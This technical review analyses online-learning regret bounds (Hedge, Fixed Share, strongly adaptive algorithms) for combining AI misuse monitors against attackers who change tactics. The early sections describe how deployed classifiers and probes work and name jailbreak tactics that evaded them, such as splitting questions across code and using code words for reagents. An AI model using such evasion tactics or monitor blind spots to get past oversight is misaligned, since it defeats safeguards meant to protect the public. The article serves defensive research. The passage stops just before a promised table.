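# Adaptive regret guarantees for safety monitors facing attackers who change tactics

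## What does a safety monitor do, and what is regret?

A safety monitor is one or more classifiers that screen an AI system's inputs and outputs while it runs, and flag or block misuse. Companies that serve large language models use monitors to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training, and requests for help with things like weapons or computer intrusion. Attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working, so a monitor that did well last month may do badly now.

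Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies prediction on a stream of data without assuming that the future will resemble the past. Its central measure is regret, the total loss from an algorithm's decisions minus the total loss from some alternative chosen in hindsight. Some algorithms have regret that provably stays small whatever data arrive, and stronger versions of regret cover cases where the best alternative changes over time. These results may suit monitoring, depending on exactly what they guarantee and which assumptions they require.

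### A deployed monitor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a monitor that the AI company Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier monitor checked requests and replies separately, which attackers exploited. Some scattered a dangerous question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the reply looked innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the request. The newer monitor scores each request and its reply together.

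A linear probe runs on all traffic. A probe is a very small classifier whose input is the model's internal activations, numbers the model already computes as it writes, so running the probe adds almost no computation. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and sums them into a score. The system smooths this score over recent tokens so that one odd word does not set off an alarm. When the smoothed score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's and blocks the exchange if the result is too high. Mixing the scores helps, apparently because probes and text classifiers tend to make different mistakes.

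The probe can escalate an exchange on weak suspicion because a user whose harmless question is escalated usually notices nothing. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a month-long shadow deployment that began in December 2025. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 5,500 (5.5%) for a closer look, and the whole system flagged about 50 (0.05%).

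A Google team has also added probes to production deployments of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) note in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that developers often pair a probe with a more accurate language-model classifier. A flagged request isn't always refused. For example, flagged biology requests to Claude Fable 5 go to a less capable model instead, as Anthropic describes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

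### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A monitor misses when it lets a harmful exchange through, and raises a false alarm when it flags a harmless one. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. For example, Alfano and colleagues set their probe to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, and report that it detected 93.1% of harmful passages at this setting.

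Anthropic's plain-language summary of Constitutional Classifiers++ gives the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper gives it as a share of all production traffic. The difference is small if attacks are very rare. Neither rate measures missed attacks, because an attack that gets through is logged among the harmless exchanges.

Misses are harder to count, so developers often use a substitute for the truth, such as a stronger classifier's labels. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess the safety of its own conversations. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a 1% false-positive rate. That figure doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed.

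The base rate is the share of exchanges that are attacks, and it affects how likely a flag is to be correct. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges. If one exchange in 100 is an attack, a little under half of its flags are correct. If one in 10,000 is an attack, a million exchanges contain 100 attacks. The same monitor catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 9,999 harmless exchanges, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

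The effect is already visible at higher base rates. *SITO* (2026), an outside test of a commercial text-safety service, estimates that if 1% of messages were harmful, 18–36% of flags would be correct in three categories of harm. This is pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because the testers wrote their harmless messages to resemble harmful ones. Real base rates may be far below 1%. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports 1,197 high-risk transcripts against 133 million exchanges, around nine per million. Nearly all of them came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards). The rate does not carry over to ordinary users, because contractors are not the public and a transcript is not the same unit as an exchange, but it gives a sense of how rare harmful content can be.

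### The monitoring game

Suppose now that an operator has N candidate monitors and does not know which to rely on. (The theory calls them experts.) In Anthropic's system they might be the probe alone at a strict threshold, the probe alone at a lax one, the Haiku classifier, and the 0.55–0.45 mix. Each round of the game has five steps:

1. An exchange arrives.
2. Every candidate monitor gives a verdict, flag or pass.
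3. The algorithm chooses a candidate, perhaps at random in proportion to its current trust in each, and acts on that candidate's verdict.
4. The operator may learn whether the exchange was in fact harmful.
5. The algorithm updates its trust, shifting it towards the candidates that have done well.

This is the standard model of learning with expert advice, described, for example, in *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023), applied to exchanges and verdicts. In this model, the algorithm receives the losses of all the candidates after each round, including those whose verdicts it did not use. That is reasonable if every candidate gave a verdict, since the true label is then enough to determine which verdicts were correct.

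Deployed monitors differ from this game in two ways. First, in a two-stage system, the compute-intensive classifier never runs on the roughly 94.5% of traffic that the probe lets pass, so it gives no verdict in most rounds. Second, the weights 0.55 and 0.45 are fixed. When Anthropic wanted fewer false alarms on biology in 2026, its staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and then retrained it. This amounts to adding a new candidate by hand, which is slower and less automatic than the process the game describes.

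The loss of a round measures how bad the decision was, on a scale from 0 to 1. A correct decision has a loss of 0. A miss can have a loss of 1 and a false alarm a smaller loss c, and the choice of c can change which monitor scores better. In the earlier example of a million exchanges with 100 attacks, suppose c = 0.2, so that one miss counts as much as five false alarms. The monitor above then has a loss of 10 from its misses and about 2,000 from its false alarms, while a useless monitor that never flags anything scores better, with a loss of 100. With c = 0.001, the monitor above scores better, with a loss of about 20 against 100. Anthropic evidently had a very small c in mind when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, reasoning that misuse there could be catastrophic.

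The comparator is whatever the algorithm competes against in hindsight. In the simplest case it is the single candidate with the lowest total loss. Writing ℓₜ(i) for the loss of candidate i in round t, and aₜ for the candidate that the algorithm followed, regret after T rounds is

Regret = Σ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minᵢ Σ ℓₜ(i),

where both sums run from t = 1 to T. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, a textbook on the subject, traces the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, who disliked the word "regret" as too emotional.

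For example, monitor A recognises questions hidden in computer code, and monitor B recognises riddles. A miss adds 1 to a monitor's total loss, and a false alarm adds 0.2. The algorithm follows whichever monitor has the lower total so far, choosing A in a tie.

| Round | Exchange | A's loss | B's loss | Totals before the round (A / B) | Algorithm follows | Algorithm's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
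| 1 | harmless | 0 | 0.2 | 0 / 0 | A | 0 |
| 2 | attack in code | 0 | 1 | 0 / 0.2 | A | 0 |
| 3 | harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 / 1.2 | A | 0 |
| 4 | attack in code | 0 | 1 | 0 / 1.2 | A | 0 |
| 5 | harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 / 2.2 | A | 0 |
| 6 | attack by riddle | 1 | 0 | 0 / 2.2 | A | 1 |
| 7 | harmless | 0 | 0 | 1 / 2.2 | A | 0 |
| 8 | attack by riddle | 1 | 0 | 1 / 2.2 | A | 1 |
| 9 | attack by riddle | 1 | 0 | 2 / 2.2 | A | 1 |
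| 10 | harmless | 0.2 | 0 | 3 / 2.2 | B | 0 |
| Total | | 3.2 | 2.2 | | | 3.0 |

The best single candidate is B, with 2.2. The algorithm lost 3.0, so its regret is 0.8, or 0.08 per round. That sounds respectable, and yet the algorithm missed every riddle. It was still leaning on A's good record from the first five rounds. Had the comparator been free to change once, from A to B after round 5, it would have lost nothing, and the regret against it would have been 3.0. (The rule in the table is also a poor one. An attacker who knows it can time each change of tactics to catch the algorithm on the wrong candidate.)

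### What "average regret goes to zero" promises

Orabona calls an algorithm "no-regret" when its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that regret divided by T shrinks towards zero or below. The textbook's opening example is a game of guessing numbers between 0 and 1, where the loss in each round is the squared error. Guessing the average of all past numbers keeps regret below 4 + 4 ln T. That bound is about 32 after a thousand rounds, or 0.03 per round, and about 59 after a million, or 0.00006 per round. It holds however the numbers are chosen, even if an adversary picks them to make the guesser lose. In the monitoring game, the bound on regret per round shrinks more slowly, but the guarantee has the same form.

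Over a long enough run, the algorithm's average loss per exchange will be hardly worse than that of the best candidate, even though nobody knew at the start which candidate that was. This guarantee is only relative to the candidates. Suppose the attackers in the table had found a disguise that neither A nor B recognises. Every attack would have got through under A, under B and under the algorithm, and regret on those rounds would have been exactly zero. Low regret shows that the operator chose well among the available monitors, but not that any of them works.

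### Three meanings of "adaptive"

Learning theorists and security researchers both use the word "adaptive" all the time, for different things.

An algorithm's adaptive regret is its largest regret over any stretch of consecutive rounds, measured against the best single candidate for that stretch. In the table, the regret against B over rounds 6 to 10 is 3.0, a failure that does not show in the ten-round total.

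An adaptive adversary is an opponent whose losses can depend on everything the algorithm has done so far (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012, *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*). An oblivious adversary's losses depend only on the current action, as if it had written down the whole sequence in advance. In monitoring, an oblivious attacker's actions do not depend on what the monitor has done, while a reactive attacker watches which prompts get through and changes tactics in response. "Reactive" is a better word here than "adaptive", which the theory uses inconsistently. For example, *Private Online Prediction from Experts* (2022) uses "adaptive regret" to mean regret against an adaptive adversary, with no mention of stretches of time.

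In security testing, an adaptive attack is one that someone builds after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives this definition, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls evaluation against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Someone who mounts an adaptive attack can still be an oblivious attacker in the monitoring game, for example by studying a frozen monitor, preparing prompts against it offline and then sending them in a fixed order.

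### What the guarantee takes for granted

The basic game assumes that the operator learns the truth after every round. A monitor's operator typically investigates what the monitor flagged and learns little about the rest. Variants of the game assume less feedback, but their guarantees are weaker.

It also assumes that losses have a ceiling. Dividing any finite set of losses by the largest makes them fit between 0 and 1, but this can shrink ordinary harms to almost nothing. In a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five and a critical jailbreak counted as 1, a low-severity jailbreak, three bands below, would count as 0.008.

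The theorems hold for any set of candidates, but anyone who takes reassurance from them is assuming that at least one candidate is good.

This interpretation of regret also assumes that the attacker does not react to the algorithm. Regret compares the algorithm with B on the exchanges that arrived. If attackers chose those exchanges by watching the algorithm's decisions, B might have faced different ones had it been in charge from the start, and the 2.2 in the table no longer describes anything that could have happened. Arora and colleagues conclude that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning against such attackers, even where the inequality still holds.

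Lastly, errors have to be recoverable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume this and essentially learn by trying every possible behaviour. Adding up losses assumes that good decisions in later rounds can dilute a miss in round 6, but they can't if that exchange gave someone a working method for making a pathogen.

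## How do algorithms keep up when the best monitor changes?

Better algorithms spread weight across all the candidate monitors and adjust it a little after each round, rather than always following the one with the best record so far. The simplest of them, Hedge, performs nearly as well as the best single candidate. Fixed Share adds one step to Hedge and performs nearly as well as the best sequence of candidates that changes only occasionally. More recent algorithms have guarantees for every stretch of rounds at once.

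### Hedge

Hedge also goes by the names multiplicative weights and exponential weights. Each of the N candidates starts with weight 1/N, and its weight is the probability that the algorithm follows it. After every round the algorithm updates the weights:

new weight of i ∝ old weight of i × exp(−η ℓₜ(i)),

where ∝ means that the algorithm rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The learning rate η is a positive number that the operator sets in advance. With η = 0.1, a candidate that misses an attack keeps about 90% of its weight before rescaling, and a candidate that decides correctly keeps all of it.

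A general theorem by Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, has Hedge as a special case. Hedge's expected regret against the best single candidate is at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The best choice of η is √(8 ln N / T), which makes the bound √((T ln N)/2). For two candidates and 2,000 rounds, the bound is about 26.

The proof tracks W, the total weight the candidates would have if the algorithm never rescaled. W starts at 1, and by Hoeffding's lemma each round multiplies it by at most exp(−η × expected loss + η²/8), so W falls a lot when the algorithm's expected loss is large. But W can't fall below the best candidate's own weight, which is (1/N) exp(−η × its total loss). Taking logarithms of these upper and lower limits on W and dividing by η gives the bound, which holds regardless of where the losses came from.

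*Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (2025) gives √(T log N) as the optimal order for regret against a fixed candidate, so algorithms can improve on this worst-case bound only by constant factors.

### One change of tactics

Suppose monitor A catches only tactic 1 and monitor B catches only tactic 2. Every exchange is an attack, and each miss adds a loss of 1. The attacker uses tactic 1 for 1,000 rounds and tactic 2 for the next 1,000, while the operator runs Hedge with η = 0.1.

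By the end of round 1,000, B has missed 1,000 attacks, and its weight is e⁻¹⁰⁰ times A's, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. From then on A misses every attack, but its weight shrinks relative to B's by only the same 10% or so a round, so the two weights take another 1,000 rounds to become equal. Over those rounds, Hedge misses about 993 of the 1,000 attacks that use tactic 2.

Hedge's regret is still very low. Either monitor alone would have missed exactly 1,000 attacks over the whole run, and Hedge's expected total is 1,000.5, so its regret is 0.5 misses, well below the bound of 32 for this η. Regret can be this low even though Hedge is useless for a thousand rounds, because the comparator is a single monitor that is also useless for half of the run.

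### Fixed Share

Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published the standard repair, Fixed Share, in 1998. After each Hedge update, every candidate gives up a small fraction α of its weight, and the algorithm divides the proceeds equally:

weight of i ← (1 − α) × weight of i + α/N.

No candidate's weight can now fall below α/N, however bad its record. (In the original version each candidate shares only with the others. Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, note that the two versions are equivalent up to a rescaling of α.)

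With α = 0.001 and everything else as before, B's weight settles at about 0.005 while the attacker uses tactic 1, because at that level the weight it loses from misses equals the weight it gains from sharing. B therefore has a much higher weight at the switch than it had under Hedge, and its weight passes A's about 46 rounds later.

| | Hedge | Fixed Share |
|---|---|---|
| B's weight at the switch | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.005 |
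| Rounds until B overtakes A | 1,000 | 46 |
| Expected misses, tactic 1 | 7 | 12 |
| Expected misses, tactic 2 | 993 | 52 |
| Regret against the best single monitor | 0.5 | −936 |
| Regret against "A, then B" | 1,000.5 | 64 |

Sharing always leaves about half a percent of Fixed Share's weight on the wrong monitor, which adds about five misses per thousand attacks even when the attacker doesn't change tactics. Raising α to 0.01 would cut the delay after a switch to about 24 rounds, but it would increase the added misses to about 50 per thousand.

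The last row of the table is the shifting regret for one change. For a comparator that changes at most m times, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that Fixed Share's expected shifting regret is at most

√( (T/2) × [ (m + 1) ln N + (T − 1) H(m/(T − 1)) ] ),

provided that the operator sets α = m/(T − 1) and chooses η to match. Here H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) is the binary entropy. With m = 0 the formula reduces to Hedge's. In the two-monitor example it comes to about 100. With the untuned values in the table the guarantee is 128, twice the actual regret of 64.

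### Why the bound holds

We can run Hedge on sequences of candidates instead of single candidates. One sequence might be "A for 1,000 rounds, then B", and another might alternate "A, B, A, B". With N candidates and T rounds, there are N^T sequences. Hedge's proof works for any set of competitors and any starting weights, and it shows that the regret against a competitor with starting weight π is at most ln(1/π)/η + ηT/8. To keep this bound small for sequences that seldom change, we need to give them large enough starting weights.

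A random process can supply the weights. It picks a candidate at random for round 1. Before each later round, it keeps the current candidate with probability 1 − α, and with probability α it draws afresh from all N. A sequence with m changes therefore has a starting weight of at least

N^−(m+1) × α^m × (1 − α)^(T−1−m).

The logarithm of its inverse, with α = m/(T − 1), is the expression in square brackets in the bound. The term (m + 1) ln N arises because the algorithm doesn't know which candidates are in the best sequence. The entropy term is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to place m changes among T − 1 gaps, and it arises because the algorithm doesn't know when the changes come. In the example, the two terms contribute 1.4 and 8.6, so the timing accounts for most of the bound.

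Storing N^T weights is infeasible, but it is also unnecessary. All sequences currently on the same monitor make the same prediction, and the random process treats them alike from then on, so the algorithm can keep just their combined weight. The rule for updating these N totals is the Fixed Share update. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) develops this view for logarithmic loss, where the proof takes one line because the mixture's total probability is at least the contribution of any one sequence. For losses between 0 and 1, each round adds the same η/8 to the regret bound as in Hedge.

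### Tuning, small losses and scores

An operator doesn't know in advance how often attackers will change tactics. Koolen and de Rooij point out that a badly chosen switching rate adds loss that grows linearly with the number of rounds, and they describe variants that lower the rate over time or learn it from the data. *Online Learning for Changing Environments using Coin Betting* (Jun, Orabona and Wright, 2017) gives a bound for Fixed Share that grows with √m if the operator knows m, the number of times the best monitor changes, and with m otherwise.

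The factor √T is also pessimistic when good monitors rarely err. Lu and Zhang (2019), in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert*, replace T by L₂, the sum of the squared losses of the best sequence. Their bound is of order

√( S L₂ ln(NT/S) ) + S ln(NT/S),

where S is the number of segments, one more than the number of changes. In the two-monitor example the best sequence loses nothing, so L₂ = 0, and with its constants filled in the bound is about 33 instead of 100. The tuning depends on L₂, however, which the operator learns only afterwards. Lu and Zhang call it highly challenging to get such a bound without that knowledge.

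The algorithm can improve more by outputting a score instead of a verdict. Some ways of grading a probability, including squared error and logarithmic loss, have a property called mixability. It lets the algorithm merge the candidates' scores into one that does at least as well as a certain exponential average of their losses, which removes the η/8 per round. For squared error, the bound that Robinson and Herbster give for Fixed Share is half the expression in square brackets above, with no square root and no factor T, which comes to 5 in the example. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) reports that shifting regret is of order √(Tm log(NT)) for bounded losses in general and m log(NT) for mixable ones.

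Running monitors on scores would suit a system that already mixes two scores, as Anthropic's does. But the system still has to turn the score into a decision to flag or pass, and a small total squared error doesn't guarantee few misses at a given threshold, especially when nearly all exchanges are harmless.

### Attackers who return to old tactics

Fixed Share's regret bound grows by ln N each time the best monitor changes, because the algorithm treats all N monitors as equally likely to be the next best one. But if an attacker has three favourite tactics, the same three monitors will keep becoming the best. Bousquet and Warmuth found an efficient way to exploit this in 2002. Their algorithm shares some weight according to its own past weight vectors instead of equally, so monitors that once did well can recover quickly. Robinson and Herbster improved the bound with an algorithm whose work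 per round is proportional to N.

Memory helps only slightly when the list of monitors is short. With 20 candidates, a million rounds and ten changes of best monitor, all among the same three, the expression in square brackets is about 158 for Fixed Share and about 146 for an ideal algorithm with memory. The difference is small because most of each total comes from locating the changes. Robinson and Herbster illustrate their bounds with 500,000 candidates, where memory helps far more.

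*Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan, October 2026) proves a limit on this idea for learners that choose a point in a continuous space, as an operator would by tuning the mixing weights of d signals instead of picking from a list. For exp-concave losses, an important class of curved losses, no efficient algorithm can fully exploit a returning comparator, even one that alternates between only two points. The proof assumes a standard conjecture about how hard it is to find hidden cliques in random hypergraphs. The limit does not apply to finite lists of candidates.

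### A guarantee for every stretch of rounds

Shifting regret is still a total over the whole run. An algorithm can do badly for a week and make up for it in the other 51, and an operator under attack that week would want to know about it. Elad Hazan and C. Seshadhri introduced adaptive regret in 2007 to cover this case. For stretches that run from round r to round s, it is

max over r ≤ s of [ Σ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minᵢ Σ ℓₜ(i) ], with both sums running from t = r to s.

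Hedge does badly after the switch in the example. B misses nothing in rounds 1,001 to 2,000, and Hedge's regret over those rounds is 993.

The definition of adaptive regret is weak for short stretches. In the game with candidate monitors, the best possible bound over T rounds grows like √T, because the whole run counts as one of the stretches. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, and a bound that large is useless for any stretch of 1,000 rounds or fewer, because the loss in each round is at most 1.

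*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) defines strongly adaptive regret, for each length τ, as the maximum regret over all stretches of exactly τ consecutive rounds. An algorithm is strongly adaptive if, for every τ, this is at most the best achievable regret for a game of τ rounds, times some power of log T, where T is the total number of rounds. A stretch of 10,000 rounds then has a regret bound of order √10,000, and the length of the whole run affects that bound only through logarithmic factors.

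Fixed Share comes close to guaranteeing low regret on stretches of every length, but each setting of its parameters α and η suits only one length. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that if the operator tunes it to τ₀, its regret with N monitors is at most √((τ₀/2) ln(eNτ₀)) on any stretch of up to τ₀ rounds. This is about 66 for two monitors and a thousand rounds. The algorithm reacts slowly to changes if tuned for long stretches and accumulates more regret over time if tuned for short ones.

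### A fresh copy for every interval

Strongly Adaptive Online Learner (SAOL), the algorithm of Daniely and colleagues, gets around the choice of length by running many learners at once. It takes any ordinary low-regret algorithm, such as Hedge, and proceeds as follows:

1. For each power of two, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it cuts the rounds into consecutive intervals of that length.
2. It starts a fresh copy of Hedge at the beginning of each interval and discards the copy at the end. At round t exactly ⌊log₂ t⌋ + 1 copies are active, which is 11 at round 2,000.
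3. A copy on an interval of length L enters with weight η_L = min(1/2, 1/√L).
4. In each round SAOL draws one active copy at random, in proportion to the weights, and follows it.
5. It then multiplies each copy's weight by 1 + η_L × (SAOL's loss − the copy's loss), so copies that beat SAOL gain weight. Short-lived copies have a large η_L and move fast.

Any stretch of rounds can be split into a few of these intervals. Rounds 1,001 to 2,000, for instance, split into intervals of 1, 2, 4, 16, 512, 256, 128, 64, 16 and 1 rounds. A copy started in the first round of each interval, so it has no memory of tactic 1. SAOL does nearly as well as that copy, which does nearly as well as monitor B. Each interval adds regret proportional to the square root of its length. The lengths at least double up to the longest interval and at least halve after it, so the sum of their square roots is at most a constant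 times the square root of the length of the whole stretch.

If the underlying algorithm has regret of at most C × T^a over T rounds, then SAOL's regret over a stretch of τ rounds ending at round s is at most

(4/(2^a − 1)) × C × τ^a + 40 log₂(s + 1) × √τ.

For Hedge, a = 1/2 and Daniely and colleagues use C = 2√(ln N). The theorem doesn't require the operator to know how long the run is, how often the attacker switches or which stretch will matter. But its constants are so large that, for the thousand rounds after the switch, the formula allows more than 14,000 misses, when at most 1,000 are possible. The theorem also assumes that the learner sees every candidate's loss, and Daniely and colleagues prove that no algorithm can be strongly adaptive if it sees only the loss of the candidate it picks.

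In 2017, Jun and colleagues improved the rate from √τ × log T to √(τ log T) with a method called Coin Betting for Changing Environments (CBCE). CBCE keeps the intervals but changes how the algorithm weighs the copies. Each copy's weight depends on the bets of an imaginary gambler, who starts with a fortune of 1 and each round bets a fraction of it on whether that copy will beat the algorithm. The outcome can be anything from −1 to 1, and the gambler grows rich if the copy keeps winning. A betting strategy that guarantees growing wealth also guarantees low regret, and the weighting step no longer needs a learning rate. Copies outside their interval count as asleep and have no weight. In experiments on expert advice and on learning distance measures, CBCE outperformed earlier algorithms of its kind.

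*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (Yang, Yang and Zhang, October 2026) gives explicit constants for CBCE. With gradient descent as the underlying learner and losses between 0 and 1, they yield a regret bound of about 2,400 for the example's last thousand rounds. That is a sixth of SAOL's bound but still above 1,000, the most regret possible over that stretch. Fixed Share's bound for the same stretch is 66, which shows how much of CBCE's bound comes from not knowing the stretch's length. These are worst-case bounds. Actual regret may be far lower, but an operator can't promise that in advance.

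Operators who care about total loss, rather than loss on each stretch, can avoid the logarithm of T. In *Online Convex Optimisation*, Pasteris, Hicks and colleagues (2024) give an algorithm, RESET, whose shifting regret is of order Σ √(τₖ ln N), where τₖ is the length of the k-th segment. The bound holds for every way of dividing the run into segments, without RESET being given the segments. RESET keeps one learner for each power of two, restarts it whenever its interval ends, and blends the learners one level at a time from the shortest interval to the longest. Earlier algorithms had an extra factor of √(ln T) unless they were given the segments. The constants are again large, giving about 995 for the example compared with 100 for Fixed Share, and RESET does not bound the regret on individual segments.

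### Comparators that drift

Dynamic regret removes the limit on the number of changes. The comparator can be any sequence u₁, …, u_T, where each uₜ may be a single candidate or divide trust among several. No algorithm can do well against every such sequence. If an attacker tosses a coin each round to choose between the two tactics, the sequence with the right candidate in every round misses nothing, while any algorithm misses half the attacks on average. So bounds on dynamic regret depend on some measure of change.

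One measure of change is path length, P = Σ ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖, the total distance the comparator moves. The optimal bound for convex losses is of order √(T(1 + P)). Moving all trust from A to B adds √2 to P, so m full switches give a bound of order √(mT), which is the shifting-regret rate without its logarithms. Moving a tenth of the trust adds only a tenth as much, so gradual changes raise the bound less. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2025) explains that the best step size depends on P, which nobody knows beforehand. A method from 2018 solves this problem by running learners tuned to a range of path lengths and weighing them against each other.

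The other common measure is the variation of the losses themselves,

V = Σ maxᵢ |ℓₜ(i) − ℓₜ₋₁(i)|, summed from t = 2 to T.

*Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2017) shows that a strongly adaptive algorithm has low dynamic regret when the total variation V is small. This is because a fixed candidate is nearly as good as a changing one on a short stretch. If we keep the candidate that is best in the stretch's first round, its loss in any later round exceeds that round's best loss by at most twice the variation within the stretch. If the run is cut into stretches of length τ, the dynamic regret is therefore at most the sum of the regrets on each stretch plus 2τV. Longer stretches reduce the first term because there are fewer restarts, but they increase the second. Balancing the two gives a rate of T^(2/3) V^(1/3), up to a logarithmic factor. The algorithm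 does not need V or τ as input.

In the two-monitor example V is 1, because the losses change once. V can be much higher in ordinary traffic. In the ten-round game, attackers changed tactics only once, from code to riddles, but V is 7.6 out of a possible 9, mostly because attacks and harmless exchanges alternate and the two monitors' losses jump each time. This makes V a poor measure of changes in tactics. It would make more sense if each round covered a day's traffic and the loss were an average.

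### How the guarantees fit together

Strong adaptivity implies most of the other guarantees. Regret against a comparator that changes m times is the sum of the regrets on its m + 1 segments. Strong adaptivity bounds each of these by roughly the square root of the segment's length, and the sum of these square roots is largest when the segments are equally long. Plain adaptive regret works the same way but gives a weaker result, because the bound on every segment depends on the length of the whole run.

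In October 2026, Yang and colleagues extended these guarantees to discounted regret, which multiplies a loss from k rounds ago by λ^k, with λ between 0 and 1, so older losses count less. With λ = 0.99, only about the last 100 rounds matter. They show that discounted regret is a weighted average of the regrets over the last round, the last two rounds, the last three and so on, all of which a strongly adaptive algorithm controls. A single run therefore covers every λ, and nobody has to choose one beforehand.

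*From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) gives a simple way to derive dynamic regret bounds from shifting regret bounds. For any drifting comparator, the proof constructs a random one that seldom changes and equals the original on average. An algorithm that keeps up with the random comparator also keeps up with the drifting one, apart from an error that depends on the random comparator's spread. The random comparator is used only in the proof, so the operator just runs the shifting-regret algorithm on suitably adjusted losses.

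| Guarantee on | Implies a guarantee on | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive regret, at most R | Shifting regret | (m + 1) R | Assos and colleagues |
| Strongly adaptive regret, at most C√τ | Shifting regret | C √((m + 1) T) | Daniely and colleagues |
| Strongly adaptive regret, order √(τ log T) | Dynamic regret, by variation | T^(2/3) V^(1/3) (log T)^(1/3) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Strongly adaptive regret, order √(τ log T) | Discounted regret, every λ | √(log T / (1 − λ)) | Yang and colleagues |
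| Shifting regret | Dynamic regret, by path length | √(T (1 + P)) | Wang and colleagues |

Daniely and colleagues note that an algorithm with optimal shifting regret can still do badly on short stretches. Over a million rounds, for example, an algorithm could miss every attack in one stretch of a thousand rounds and still meet a shifting-regret bound of several thousand.

Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 concerns curved losses, where better rates are possible. For strongly convex losses, which have at least a fixed amount of curvature everywhere, the method of Wang and colleagues has dynamic regret of order T^(1/3) P^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. This improves on the best earlier bound by a factor of d^(2/3), where d is the number of quantities the learner tunes. *Dual Adaptivity* (2025) presents universal algorithms for adaptive regret, meant to work across different classes of convex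 loss. When an algorithm picks a monitor at random and acts on its verdict, the losses are linear in the weights, and for these losses the new methods mostly reach known rates by simpler means. *Dynamic Regret Reduces to Kernelized Static Regret* (2025) treats the changing comparator as one fixed function of time, so an algorithm built to compete with a fixed comparator can be used. For linear losses, it recovers the known √(PT) rate, up to logarithmic factors.

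## How large are the guarantees next to the number and severity of attacks?

The bounds in the last section are far too loose to be useful for ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare. They are moderately informative for a stream made up only of known attacks. In either case, they do not limit the harm a single miss can do.

### A million exchanges

Suppose an operator has 20 candidate monitors, screens a million exchanges, and wants to do nearly as well as the best sequence of monitors that changes ten times. The Fixed Share bound works out as follows:

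1. The choice of monitors contributes (m + 1) ln N = 11 × 3.0 = 33.
2. The timing of the changes contributes (T − 1) H(m/(T − 1)) = 125.
3. The sum is 158. Multiplying it by T/2 gives 79 million.
4. The square root is about 8,900.

A miss adds 1 to the loss, so the guarantee allows about 8,900 more misses than the best sequence makes, or a mixture of misses and false alarms with the same total loss. If one exchange in 10,000 is an attack, the run contains 100 attacks. If a false alarm adds 0.001, the bound is vacuous, because a monitor that never flags anything satisfies it despite missing all 100 attacks, and so does a monitor that flags everything, with a total loss of about 1,000.

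If attackers change tactics only ten times in total, the bound grows roughly like √T while the number of attacks grows in proportion to T. Even then, the attacks outnumber the allowed errors only after about 12.6 billion exchanges. If attackers keep changing tactics ten times per million exchanges, the bound also grows in proportion to T and stays at nearly 90 times the number of attacks, however long the system runs.

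### Bounds that depend on the losses

The factor T appears because Hedge's proof adds η/8 to the bound for every round, as if the candidates always disagreed as much as possible. But when every candidate passes a harmless exchange, all the losses are zero and the weights don't change, so nothing needs to be added for that round. Small-loss bounds, also called first-order bounds, avoid this excess. Like Lu and Zhang's bound, they depend on the comparator's losses instead of the number of rounds.

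We can get one for Fixed Share by changing a single step. For any loss ℓ between 0 and 1,

exp(−ηℓ) ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−η)) ℓ.

Using this inequality in place of Hoeffding's lemma gives

expected loss ≤ (η L* + B) / (1 − e^(−η)),

where L* is the loss of the best sequence and B is the sum from step 3 above. If the best sequence makes no errors, a large η brings the bound close to B itself.

The table shows both kinds of bound for ten switches among 20 monitors, with one attack in 10,000 exchanges. The last two columns assume the best choice of η and ignore the best sequence's false alarms.

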